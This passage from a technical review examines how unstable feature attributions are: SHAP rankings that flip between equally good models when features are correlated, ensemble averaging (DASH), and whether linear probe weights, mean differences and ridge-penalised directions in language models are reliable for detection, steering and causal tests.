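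Completeness is the easiest property to give up. In the example with a correlation of 0.99, conditional SHAP split the credit almost evenly for both models, with a tiny lead for whichever feature the model used. The order flips between the models, so the theorem applies, but a sensible reader would call both results a tie. Caraker and colleagues tested a method that refuses to rank two features if the confidence intervals of their credits overlap. It ranked about 22 of 40 correlated pairs. At a correlation of 0.9, the flip rate for the pairs it ranked was 3.1%, compared with 18.7% for single models that had to rank every pair.

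### When only one model matters

Researchers who study a language model usually work with one fixed set of weights. If they claim that this model's refusals depend more on one latent than on another, the opposite order in a differently trained model is no evidence against the claim. Caraker and colleagues agree that the theorem is about the whole Rashomon set, not a single deployed model. They distinguish between explaining what one model learned, which calls for faithfulness, and explaining what models of that kind learn, which calls for stability.

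It is fair to demand that equally good models agree on a ranking when the claim extends beyond one model. "Age drives loan defaults" is a claim about the world, so it shouldn't depend on a random seed. A claim that the developer's next model will rely on the same features also covers several models. Part of the explanation may itself be trained, such as a probe or the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. Each of these has its own Rashomon set, meaning a set of equally good alternatives, even if the language model underneath never changes. In that case, the relevant comparison is between equally good probes or dictionaries, which takes much less compute than comparing equally good language models.

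Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 applicants whom the models denied, 43% got a different main reason depending on the model. Each reason may well have been faithful to the model it explained. An applicant who wants to know why the bank's model turned them down should get that model's reason, but they can't rely on it to decide what to improve before applying again next year, when the bank may have retrained the model.

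### First-mover bias in boosted trees

Most of this evidence comes from boosted trees. A boosted model is a sum of small decision trees trained one after another, each predicting the errors left by the earlier ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that this process favours whichever correlated feature the model happens to use first. In their account, the first tree removes part of the signal that the features share, and the remaining errors then slightly favour the same feature. Later trees therefore keep choosing it, and its lead grows.

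In their work on the theorem, Caraker and colleagues derive a prediction from this idea. Once the model has used $x_1$, only the part of $x_2$ that $x_1$ doesn't already supply is new, and this part has a variance of $1-\rho^2$. If the features receive splits in proportion to 1 and $1-\rho^2$, and credit in proportion to splits, the ratio of their credits is

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

This is the same expression as the variance inflation factor. It predicts that at a correlation of 0.95 the first mover will get about ten times as much credit as the other feature. The measured ratios of split counts are much smaller:

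| | $\rho = 0.3$ | $\rho = 0.7$ | $\rho = 0.9$ | $\rho = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 1.10 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Trees of depth 1 (stumps) | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

The prediction fails because it assumes that a tree captures all the signal in the feature it uses. A stump has only one split, so it can separate high values from low ones but can't distinguish between a high value and a very high one. If a feature is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the split is at its mean, the two halves have averages of $\pm\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The stump therefore captures a fraction $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the variance. Putting this fraction into the formula gives

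$$\frac{1}{1-\frac{2}{\pi}\rho^2},$$

which is 2.35 at a correlation of 0.95. The fraction that fits the data best is slightly lower, 0.60, and gives 2.18.

The results for deeper trees need other explanations. A tree of depth 3 can split on several features from the same group, which evens out the split counts. At depth 10, the ratio is already above 2 at a correlation of 0.3, so most of the imbalance there has little to do with correlation. Credit also matches split counts only roughly, especially in deeper trees.

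The mechanism itself is open to doubt. Let $y = x_1 + x_2$, and let the first step subtract a fraction $\eta$ of the best linear prediction of $y$ from $x_1$. The covariances of what remains with the two features are

$$(1+\rho)(1-\eta) \text{ for } x_1, \qquad (1+\rho)(1-\eta\rho) \text{ for } x_2.$$

The covariance with $x_2$ is larger, so the next step should choose $x_2$, which corrects the head start. The same thing happens with stumps that split at the mean, even though real trees aren't linear steps.

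The first-mover paper does contain evidence that long sequences of trees make credit more uneven. In a simulation with five equally important features correlated at 0.9, the top feature's share of the group's credit grew steadily as Caraker and colleagues added trees to a single model. The share stayed flat when they divided the same number of trees among independent models. A first-mover effect would explain this, but so would ordinary overfitting, because longer training also fits the difference between correlated features more closely, and the data hardly constrain that difference.

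In the same paper, one very large model with about 15,000 trees gave the least reproducible rankings of any method. Its average rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.927 at a feature correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.952 for an ordinary tuned model. But the large model also scored lower when features were uncorrelated, at 0.955 against 0.972, and it made worse predictions. About two thirds of the gap was therefore present without any feature correlation.

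### How often rankings flip

Caraker and colleagues use two definitions of the flip rate, so flip rates have to be compared carefully. The first is the share of pairs of models that rank two features in opposite orders. The second is the share of models that give the less common order. If one model in ten ranks the two features differently from the rest, the flip rate is 18% by the first definition and 10% by the second.

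The main example uses 50 boosted models trained on a dataset of 569 breast tumours with 30 measurements each. "Worst perimeter" and "worst area" correlate at 0.98, and their flip rate was 48%. The models were therefore split over which ranked higher, roughly 60 to 40 by the pairwise definition of flip rate or 52 to 48 by the other. Either way, a single model's ranking of these two measurements is close to worthless as evidence about tumours.

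Strong correlation alone doesn't produce flips. In the same dataset, mean area and the mean number of concave points correlate at 0.82, but their flip rate was 2% because their importances clearly differ. In real data on 32,581 loans, no correlated pair was unstable. Age and length of credit history correlate at 0.86 there, but age received about three times as much attribution. In an artificial credit dataset, income and credit score correlated at 0.98 and never flipped.

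Part of the measured instability comes from the experimental design. In the breast cancer experiment, each seed also changed how the data was split into training and test sets, and 37% of the 435 feature pairs had a flip rate above 10%. When Caraker and colleagues kept the split fixed, that share fell to 23%. They attribute the difference to the changing test set, but fixing the split also fixed the training data, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. The remaining flips come from the random subsets of rows that each tree sees. Without random subsets of rows or columns, all 50 models gave identical rankings.

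Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, but their bar for instability was low. They trained 20 boosted models on each dataset and counted it as unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate over 10%. The unstable share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest, which is unsurprising, since more features mean more pairs that could flip.

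Caraker and colleagues call the 68% figure conservative, because a sample of 20 models often misses a pair whose true flip rate is near the threshold. But by their calculation, a pair that only 5% of models rank in the opposite order has a 7.5% chance of being wrongly counted as unstable. Ten such pairs, if independent, would make a dataset look unstable more than half the time. The survey shows that most datasets contain at least one doubtful comparison, but it doesn't show that most comparisons are doubtful.

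Feature rankings were less stable for neural networks than for trees on the breast cancer data. Across 20 small networks, 87% of feature pairs had a flip rate above 10%.

### The test on DistilBERT

The evidence on language models is much thinner. Caraker and colleagues took ten sentences and ranked the words in each by how much attention they received from the other words, averaged over all heads and layers of DistilBERT. They then checked how often neighbouring tokens swapped places between versions of the model:

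| How the versions differ | Versions | Neighbouring pairs with flip rate above 10% | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to the attention weights | 10 | 88% | 0.637 |
| Fine-tuned with different seeds, one pass over the data | 5 | 14.5% | 0.956 |
| Fine-tuned with different seeds, three passes | 5 | 14.5% | 0.965 |

The fine-tuned models show the effect of retraining better than the noisy versions do, because the added noise was roughly 20 times as large as the changes from fine-tuning. Caraker and colleagues describe the noisy versions as the full Rashomon set, but a model must perform well to belong to that set, and adding noise to the weights doesn't guarantee that it will. The fine-tuned models all started from the same pretrained network, though, so models with separate pretraining might disagree more.

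With five models, the pairwise flip rate is 40% if just one model ranks two words in the opposite order from the rest. "Not" and "bad" had that rate after fine-tuning, so four models ranked them in one order and the fifth reversed it. Five models are too few to distinguish a pair of words that flips occasionally from one that flips often.

The larger problem is that a token can receive a lot of attention without affecting the model's answer, so attention doesn't measure how much the token contributed to that answer. The researchers also didn't vary how strongly the tokens were correlated, so the test can't show that correlation caused the flips. They call the result suggestive and don't claim that it extends the theorem to language models.

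### Averaging over many models

If single models rank features arbitrarily, one remedy is to train many models and average their attributions. Caraker and colleagues call their version DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP). The simplest form computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each of $M$ independently trained models, then averages these values across the models. The variance of this final average is proportional to $1/M$. The full version also varies the training settings and selects models that use different features.

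Most of DASH's benefit comes from averaging. The first-mover paper reports that on the breast cancer data, the rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.376 for a single tuned model, 0.862 for an average over models that differed only in their seeds, and 0.925 for full DASH. In linear simulations, plain seed averaging did as well as DASH, but DASH did modestly better when relationships were nonlinear and correlation was strong. DASH also scored high on accuracy in the simulations, but they defined the correct answer as equal credit within each correlated group, which is what DASH aims to produce.

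For a pair as close as worst perimeter and worst area, averaging needs a lot of models. Caraker and colleagues report these flip rates:

| Models averaged | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.448 | 0.438 | 0.452 | 0.298 | 0.000 |

Averaging ten models didn't reduce the flip rate, and with 25 it was still 30%. The rate was zero with 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models. Drawing 50 models without replacement from a pool of 50 gives the same ensemble every time, so the flip rate has to be zero.

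Their own theory also implies that 50 is too few. The number of models needed for a 5% chance of getting the order wrong is about

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the average difference between the two features' credits and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. For this pair $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.15, so $M$ is about 120. By the same theory, a fresh ensemble of 50 would give the wrong order about 14% of the time, and two fresh ensembles would disagree about a quarter of the time.

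Averaging over more models never settles the order of two interchangeable features. Their averages get closer but are almost never exactly equal, and either order remains equally likely, so DASH needs a rule for declaring ties. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference by its standard error and treat the pair as tied if the result is below 1.96. They say that pairs above this threshold have flip rates of at most about 2.5%, plus a correction for small ensembles. Passing the test is evidence about the order of the averages, and the order in a single model can easily differ. The correction is so large that, by their formula, a pair that just passes with five models could still have the opposite order in 19% of single models, and a pair that just passes with 25 models could have it in 35%.

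The average may also not match any actual model. If half of all training runs use only $x_1$ and the other half only $x_2$, DASH will give the features equal credit, but deleting $x_2$ from a deployed model that uses only $x_1$ would change nothing. Averaging is therefore a poor way to debug a single model, though it is good for learning what models of a certain kind tend to rely on. It is also impractical for large language models, since it would mean pretraining 25 or even 120 of them to explain one. Averaging over probes is far more realistic.

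### Different answers from the same model

Rankings can also change without retraining. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP repeatedly on the same prediction of the same model. Each run can give a different result because the usual software fills in missing features from a random sample of the data. The researchers call this explanation multiplicity, though their formal definition also covers differences that come from retraining. They used four datasets, several types of model and five runs with 100 sampled rows each.

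How serious the instability looked depended on the measure. The runs seemed nearly identical when their complete lists of attributions were compared by distance, but the top features often changed. The worst case was a transformer trained on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, where two runs disagreed about the most important feature 42.9% of the time. A more sophisticated sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. On two smaller datasets, the top feature stayed the same in 96% to 97% of runs.

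The rankings probably changed because several features had nearly equal credit and a small sampling error was enough to reorder them. This can happen without correlated features, and Hwang and colleagues found unstable rankings even for predictions that the model made with high confidence.

This noise can look like disagreement between models, so it is worth measuring separately. Caraker and colleagues measured it by explaining one fixed network 20 times. They found that 11% of feature pairs were unstable with 50 sampled rows and 4% with 200 rows, compared with 87% across retrained networks. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally mattered more on small datasets and rerunning SHAP mattered more on large ones. The breast cancer data fit this pattern. Caraker and colleagues averaged the credits over many cases, which cancels much of the sampling noise, while Hwang and colleagues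 explained single predictions.

Replacing the random sample with a fixed summary of the data can make the runs agree, but the resulting credits may differ from those computed with the full dataset. When Hwang and colleagues summarised the data by the centres of 100 clusters, the runs varied much less. On the borrower data, however, the credits were about three to eight times as far from the full-dataset credits as those from random samples were, and the top three features usually differed substantially.

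## Probe weights as evidence of what a model represents

Training a probe doesn't change the language model, so when two equally good probes have different weights, the difference comes from the probes and their data. This matters because people read large weights as a sign of where the model represents a concept. They also add the weight vector to the model's activations as it runs to push its behaviour towards the concept, a technique called steering.

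### Fitting a linear probe

To build a probe for whether a statement is true, a researcher runs the model on labelled statements and saves the activations at one layer, often at the last token. Each statement becomes a vector $h_j$ of several thousand numbers with a label $y_j$, which is 1 for true and −1 for false. Logistic regression then chooses the weights $w$ and the bias $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_j (w \cdot h_j + b)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2.$$

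The sum is small when true statements get high scores and false ones get low scores. The last term, a ridge penalty, keeps the weights small. Researchers often rescale every coordinate to the same variance first, so that the penalty applies equally to all of them. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries several values of $\lambda$ and keeps the one with the best accuracy on separate validation examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a fixed value of 10.

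Without the penalty, the problem of fitting the probe often has no solution. If there are fewer examples than coordinates, some direction will almost always separate the two classes perfectly. Doubling the weights then makes every correct answer more confident and lowers the loss, so the weights can grow without limit. The penalty keeps the weights finite, but many different directions still separate the examples about equally well.

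*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes a probe with 2,049 parameters trained on 64 examples, and warns that its accuracy may be robust while its direction is noisy. The researchers retrain each probe on 200 resampled datasets and call the original direction stable if its average cosine similarity with the retrained directions is above 0.8. This test is lenient because each resampled dataset contains about 64% of the original example pairs.

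Changing only a probe's regularisation penalty can replace nearly all of the features with large weights. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues fitted logistic probes to activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model, with four penalty settings. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%. But of the 30 features with the largest weights in the unpenalised probe, 23 stayed in the top 30 under the weakest penalty, 18 under a stronger one and only 4 under the strongest. Training accuracy was therefore no basis for choosing between these lists, though accuracy on new statements may have varied more.

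### Mean difference and discriminant

A simpler kind of probe takes the average activation for true statements and subtracts the average for false ones. This mean difference, $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, needs no optimisation, but it ignores how the activations vary within each class. The linear discriminant takes this variation into account by multiplying the mean difference by the inverse covariance:

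$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within the classes. Of all linear scores, this one has the largest gap between the classes relative to the spread inside them. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, logistic regression estimates the same direction.

Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 within the classes and correlate at 0.9, and the mean difference is $(1, 0.8)$. The discriminant is

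$$\frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.47 \\ -0.53 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second feature gets a negative weight even though its average value is higher in the positive class. This is negative suppression, as in the regression example.

The discriminant and the mean difference are 58 degrees apart, but they classify almost equally well. If the classes are normally distributed, the discriminant scores a random positive example above a random negative one 76.6% of the time (an AUROC of 0.766), and the mean difference does so 74.6% of the time.

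The discriminant is also much more sensitive to the data than the mean difference is. Raising the second entry of the mean difference from 0.8 to 0.95 turns the mean difference by 5 degrees but turns the discriminant by 39 degrees, to $(0.76, 0.26)$, and changes the sign of its second weight. On the new data, the old discriminant would still have an AUROC of 0.749, compared with 0.762 for the new one.

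In effect, the mean difference evaluates each feature on its own, while the discriminant measures what each adds to the others. The same choice arises in regression, where a predictor can be entered alone or after all the others. Applying the filter-to-pattern conversion to the discriminant gives the mean difference.

### Why unpenalised weights load on quiet directions

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) explain where the unstable part of the weights comes from. They study linear regression probes, which predict a number such as a birth year, because their weights have an exact formula.

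The derivation uses principal components, which are directions at right angles to each other along which the activations are uncorrelated. Let $z_j$ be the position of example $j$ along one component and $f_j$ its target value, both with a mean of zero. Because the components are uncorrelated, the squared error contains no products of weights on different components. Each weight $w$ can therefore be found separately, by minimising

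$$\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w\left(\sum_j z_j^2 + \lambda\right) = \sum_j z_j f_j$, and dividing by the number of examples $n$ gives

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}(z, f)}{\text{var}(z) + \lambda/n}.$$

Now take a component that has nothing to do with the target. In a finite sample its covariance with the target won't be exactly zero. It will typically be about $\sigma_z \sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_z$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Without a penalty, the size of its weight is then about

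$$\frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_z\sqrt{n}},$$

which grows without limit as $\sigma_z$ shrinks. So the less the activations vary along an irrelevant direction, the more weight it gets.

For instance, a dataset might have 8,000 examples and a target with variance 1. One component has a standard deviation of 3 and correlates with the target at 0.5. Another has a standard deviation of 0.01 and covaries with the target only by chance.

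| | Loud, related component | Quiet, unrelated component |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 9 | 0.0001 |
| Covariance with the target | 1.5 | 0.00011 |
| Weight with no penalty | 0.17 | 1.12 |
| Weight with $\lambda = 10{,}000$ | 0.15 | 0.00009 |

Without a penalty, the quiet component has 98% of the squared weight but adds only about 0.0001 to the variance of the predictions, while the loud component adds 0.25. A probe can therefore predict well even though the direction of its weight vector is almost entirely noise.

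The penalty keeps the denominator from falling below a minimum, which nearly eliminates the low-variance component's weight. If the penalty is very large, the variances stop mattering and the weights become proportional to the covariances. For a yes-or-no target, those covariances are proportional to the difference between the two class means. Raising the penalty therefore moves a regression probe from the discriminant towards the mean difference.

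The same problem arises with just two correlated features. With a correlation of 0.9, their principal components are their sum, which has high variance, and their difference, which has low variance. The discriminant's negative weight in the earlier example comes from the difference. Rescaling each feature separately doesn't help, because both features in that example already have a variance of 1.

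### How much the direction changes in practice

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks. They saved activations while a model wrote out its reasoning, then copied each one into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. Some copies led to the right answer, and the researchers trained logistic probes that predicted which ones would.

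The researchers divided each task's questions into five parts, called folds, and trained five versions of every probe, each without one of the folds. Accuracy hardly depended on the fold. The average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen, and the standard deviation across folds was typically 0.011. The weight vectors agreed less well. For each probe, Mehrafarin and Konstas took the two versions that were least alike, and the table gives the median cosine similarity of these pairs:

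| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight vectors | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Patterns | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mean differences | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A cosine of 0.82 is an angle of 35 degrees. Any two versions also shared three quarters of their training questions, so probes trained on separate questions would probably agree less. The weights also pointed far away from the patterns, with median cosines of 0.30 and 0.23, so they would have been badly wrong as a description of how the two kinds of activation differ.

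These probes already had a penalty, chosen by cross-validation. Gao, Zhu and colleagues show more clearly how much a well-chosen penalty helps. They repeatedly dropped a random 20% of the training data and refitted their probes. The median agreement between refits was 0.90 when they tuned the penalty each time and 0.81 with a preset penalty. Mean differences were even more stable, but their accuracy, averaged over layers, was 7 percentage points lower than that of the tuned probes across six models and six datasets.

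Logistic weights and mean differences sometimes point in nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports cosines of 0.98 and 0.99 between them for compassion in two models. For honesty, the cosine was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more. The penalty may also matter, since a strong enough one pushes logistic weights towards the mean difference.

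A stable mean difference may still depend on how the researcher wrote the prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed mean differences for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered Llama 2-7B-Chat about equally well overall. Agreement of 0.99 between folds therefore shows that the mean difference is stable for one way of collecting the data. It doesn't show that the model has no other direction for the concept.

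### Different weights can give the same scores

Cosine similarity can make two probes look more different than they are, because it counts weight on directions along which the activations barely vary. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, recommend an alternative that takes the data into account:

$$\text{MCS}(u, v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma_x v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma_x u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma_x v}},$$

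where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of all the activations, with both classes together. This is simply the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same examples. In the two-feature example with balanced classes, the mean difference and the discriminant have an ordinary cosine of 0.53 but a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.93.

Ying and colleagues tested the measure on probes trained on one dataset and applied to another. They used 24 datasets about truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, and three models of up to 70 billion parameters. They also trained a reference probe on each target dataset, then checked whether a transferred probe's similarity to the reference probe predicted its AUROC on held-out examples from the target dataset.

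| Setting | $R^2$ with Mahalanobis cosine | $R^2$ with ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama 70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama 70B, general language tasks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama 8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen 7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.656 |

On the general language tasks, the angle between two weight vectors barely predicted how well a probe would transfer. A better measure accounted for the correlations between coordinates. When the researchers ignored those correlations and used only each coordinate's variance, $R^2$ on those tasks fell from 0.936 to 0.002.

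The result shows that a low ordinary cosine between two refitted probes isn't evidence that they would classify new examples differently, though it is unsurprising that a probe performs well if its scores correlate with those of a good probe. The method requires labelled data from the target dataset to train the reference probe, and the fit is worse ($R^2 = 0.79$) with mean-difference probes. It also applies only to the probes' scores. Steering adds the weight vector itself to the activations, so two probes with nearly identical scores can still have very different effects on the model.

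### Detection and steering

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, point out that "the direction of a feature" has two meanings. For detection, it is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the classes. For steering, it is the direction to move an activation so that the model treats the feature as having the opposite value. The two can differ if the model represents another feature along an overlapping direction.

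Marks and Tegmark (2023) argue in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression weights can differ from the direction along which a model represents truth. Suppose the model represents an unrelated property along a direction that overlaps with the truth direction. The property then adds noise along the truth direction, and logistic regression tilts its weights to avoid that noise. This can happen even if truth and the property are statistically independent. They found that mean differences classified statements about as accurately as logistic weights and had more influence on the model's output.

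The two-feature example suggests why. Adding the discriminant $(1.47, -0.53)$ raises the first feature and lowers the second, even though the positive class is higher on both and the features normally move together. Relative to the variation within a class, a step of length 1 in this direction is as unusual as a move of 2.9 standard deviations, compared with 0.8 for the same step along the mean difference. Adding the discriminant is therefore more likely to give later layers activations unlike any they handled in training.

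Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested detection and steering along a whole range of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta,$$

which runs from the discriminant end at small $\lambda$ to the mean difference at large $\lambda$. They used truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. To keep the comparison fair, they adjusted the strength of each push until it changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

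Detection worked best with $\lambda$ close to the average within-class variance, where AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best closer to the mean difference, with $\lambda$ between 10 and 316 times the average within-class variance. In a sweep over layers, the best $\lambda$ was larger for steering than for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

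How much the choice of direction mattered depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two was 27% to 56% more effective. But the texts used to compute the sentiment directions differed from those used to test steering. When Sadeghi and Becker matched the texts, this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

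The discriminant, with some penalty, is thus the better choice for detection, and the mean difference is a sensible starting point for steering, though steering with it can fail badly. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B about real and invented places, people and events in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. The mean difference separated the two kinds of question perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less and fabricate more. They built another direction from the model's output weights for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately". This direction also detected invented entities nearly perfectly, and adding it reduced fabricated answers from about 70% to 40%. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.11.

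Galeone and colleagues suspect that the mean difference captured the structure of the prompts. This is a general risk because anything that correlates with the label contributes to the mean difference, even if the model doesn't use it for the behaviour in question. Paired examples reduce the risk because, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* notes, subtracting one member of a pair from the other cancels whatever they share. But subtraction can't remove a difference that appears in every pair.

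### A causal test of probe directions

Emneby and colleagues tested whether their unpenalised probes had found directions that the model uses. They gave Llama-2-7B the names of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century, each in a sentence ending "was born in 19", and fitted probes for birth year to the activations at layer 8. The next digit gives the decade, so they could compute the mean decade from the model's predictions for that digit.

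To test a direction, the researchers chose two people, such as one born in the 1920s and one born in the 1980s. They replaced the first person's value along that direction with the second person's and left the rest of the activation unchanged. If the model uses the direction for birth years, its expected decade should move towards the 1980s. The intervention loss is the average squared distance between the expected decade after the swap and the second person's actual birth decade.

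For comparison, they used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction by minimising the intervention loss itself, so its result is roughly the best a single direction can do in this test. They also fitted ridge probes with about a dozen different penalties and picked the one with the lowest intervention loss.

| Direction | Prediction error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to the causally trained direction |
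|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Best ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Causally trained direction | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The unpenalised probe predicted birth years best on the data used to fit it, but swapping values along its direction had practically no effect on the output, and its loss of 13.7 was the same as with no intervention. The best ridge probe roughly halved the loss and came close to the causally trained direction, even though causal data had only helped to choose its penalty and was not used to fit its weights.

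An ordinary test on new people would have raised suspicion. With 80% of the data used for training, the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 on the training people to 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. This is expected with 4,096 coordinates and 8,000 examples, since thousands of low-variance components can each fit a little noise.

Held-out accuracy isn't always a sufficient check, though. Emneby and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer another group had trained to predict sequences from a simple random process with three hidden states. Its activations encode how likely each hidden state is. The unpenalised probe recovered these probabilities about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe on held-out sequences, yet steering with it had almost no effect. When the researchers fitted the probes to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols,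 which rules out sampling noise, the intervention loss was 0.214 for the unpenalised probe and 0.002 for the best ridge probe.

In that exhaustive test, a single component with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ held 91.5% of the unpenalised probe's squared weight. A variance this small could be mostly rounding error, though Emneby and colleagues do not settle where it comes from. If it is rounding error, the toy result is a strong reason to distrust unpenalised regression but weaker evidence about ordinary low-variance directions in large models.

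Components that have no effect individually could still have one in combination, so the researchers ran the causal search within the 100 components that had the most weight in the unpenalised Llama probe. They found no direction that worked, but the check was partial because these components held only 35% of the probe's squared weight. High variance alone does not explain the ridge probe's direction either, since the probe put little weight on the top principal component, whose variance was about 6,700 times that of the ridge direction.

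The positive result for ridge probes is narrower than the negative result for unpenalised ones. It comes from one language model, one concept and a continuous target, while most probes in practice are logistic classifiers. Even the best ridge probe removed less than half of the original intervention loss. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its effect under intervention, but they don't report how well the more common method, choosing it by held-out accuracy, would have done.

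The study by Mehrafarin and Konstas also shows that stability can't replace a causal test. For each question, they built a separate direction from activations that led to the right answer and activations that didn't. Llama's accuracy was 46% when the prompt asked for only the answer. Turning its activation towards the question's direction raised accuracy to 85%, although the model then wrote out short steps for questions that needed calculation. But when they averaged these directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%. A stable difference between two classes, averaged over many questions, may not be the difference that helps the model answer any one of them.

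### Which features carry the effect

Even when a probe's direction influences the model, the features with the most weight in it may not be responsible. Tiwari and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct after telling it to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a truth direction from earlier work that has no penalty to tune. Removing the whole direction from the activations flipped 18.1% of the model's answers, so the direction clearly influenced the model.

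They then ranked the 16,384 latents of a sparse autoencoder by how closely their directions matched the probe's. They also ranked the latents using gradients, which measure how strongly the answer responds to a small change in each latent. The two rankings shared 2 of their top 16 latents and 22 of their top 200, which is a small minority but far more than expected by chance.

Finally, they deleted different sets of 16 latents and counted how many answers flipped:

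| Latents deleted | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest match to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The latents closest to the probe's direction had only a third of the effect of those that contributed most to its score. The two sets differ because a latent's contribution depends on how strongly it fires, while its match with the probe's direction does not. A latent can point exactly along the probe's direction but rarely be active, much as the quiet component in the ridge example had a large weight but almost no effect on the predictions.

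The study is therefore better evidence against reading raw weights than against probes in general. The set of latents that moved the probe's score most also flipped the most answers, and its effect was close to that of removing the whole direction. The contrast between latents that the probe shares with the gradient ranking and those that only the probe favours is also less secure than it looks in the main figures. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the latents on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the shared latents flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only ones 8.5%.

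When the researchers deleted the shared latents, 90 answers flipped, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The latents evidently pushed the model towards answering "True" whether or not the statement was true, so the flipped answers don't show that these latents represent truth. The experiment also covers only one model, one layer and one dictionary.

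## How correlation changes the features a sparse autoencoder learns

Tiwari and colleagues took the latents of their sparse autoencoder as given and asked which ones mattered. Correlation also affects which latents the autoencoder learns. In a regression, correlation makes it harder to divide credit between two predictors, but the predictors themselves stay the same. A sparse autoencoder, however, can merge two correlated features into one latent, or learn a latent that takes over part of what another would represent. This happens before attribution, so even a perfect attribution method would divide credit among the wrong latents.

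### Training a sparse autoencoder

To train a sparse autoencoder, a researcher runs the language model on a large amount of text and saves the activations $h$ at one layer. The autoencoder then computes

$$z = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ says how strongly one latent fires, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction which that latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. The function $\sigma$ is usually a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises

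$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

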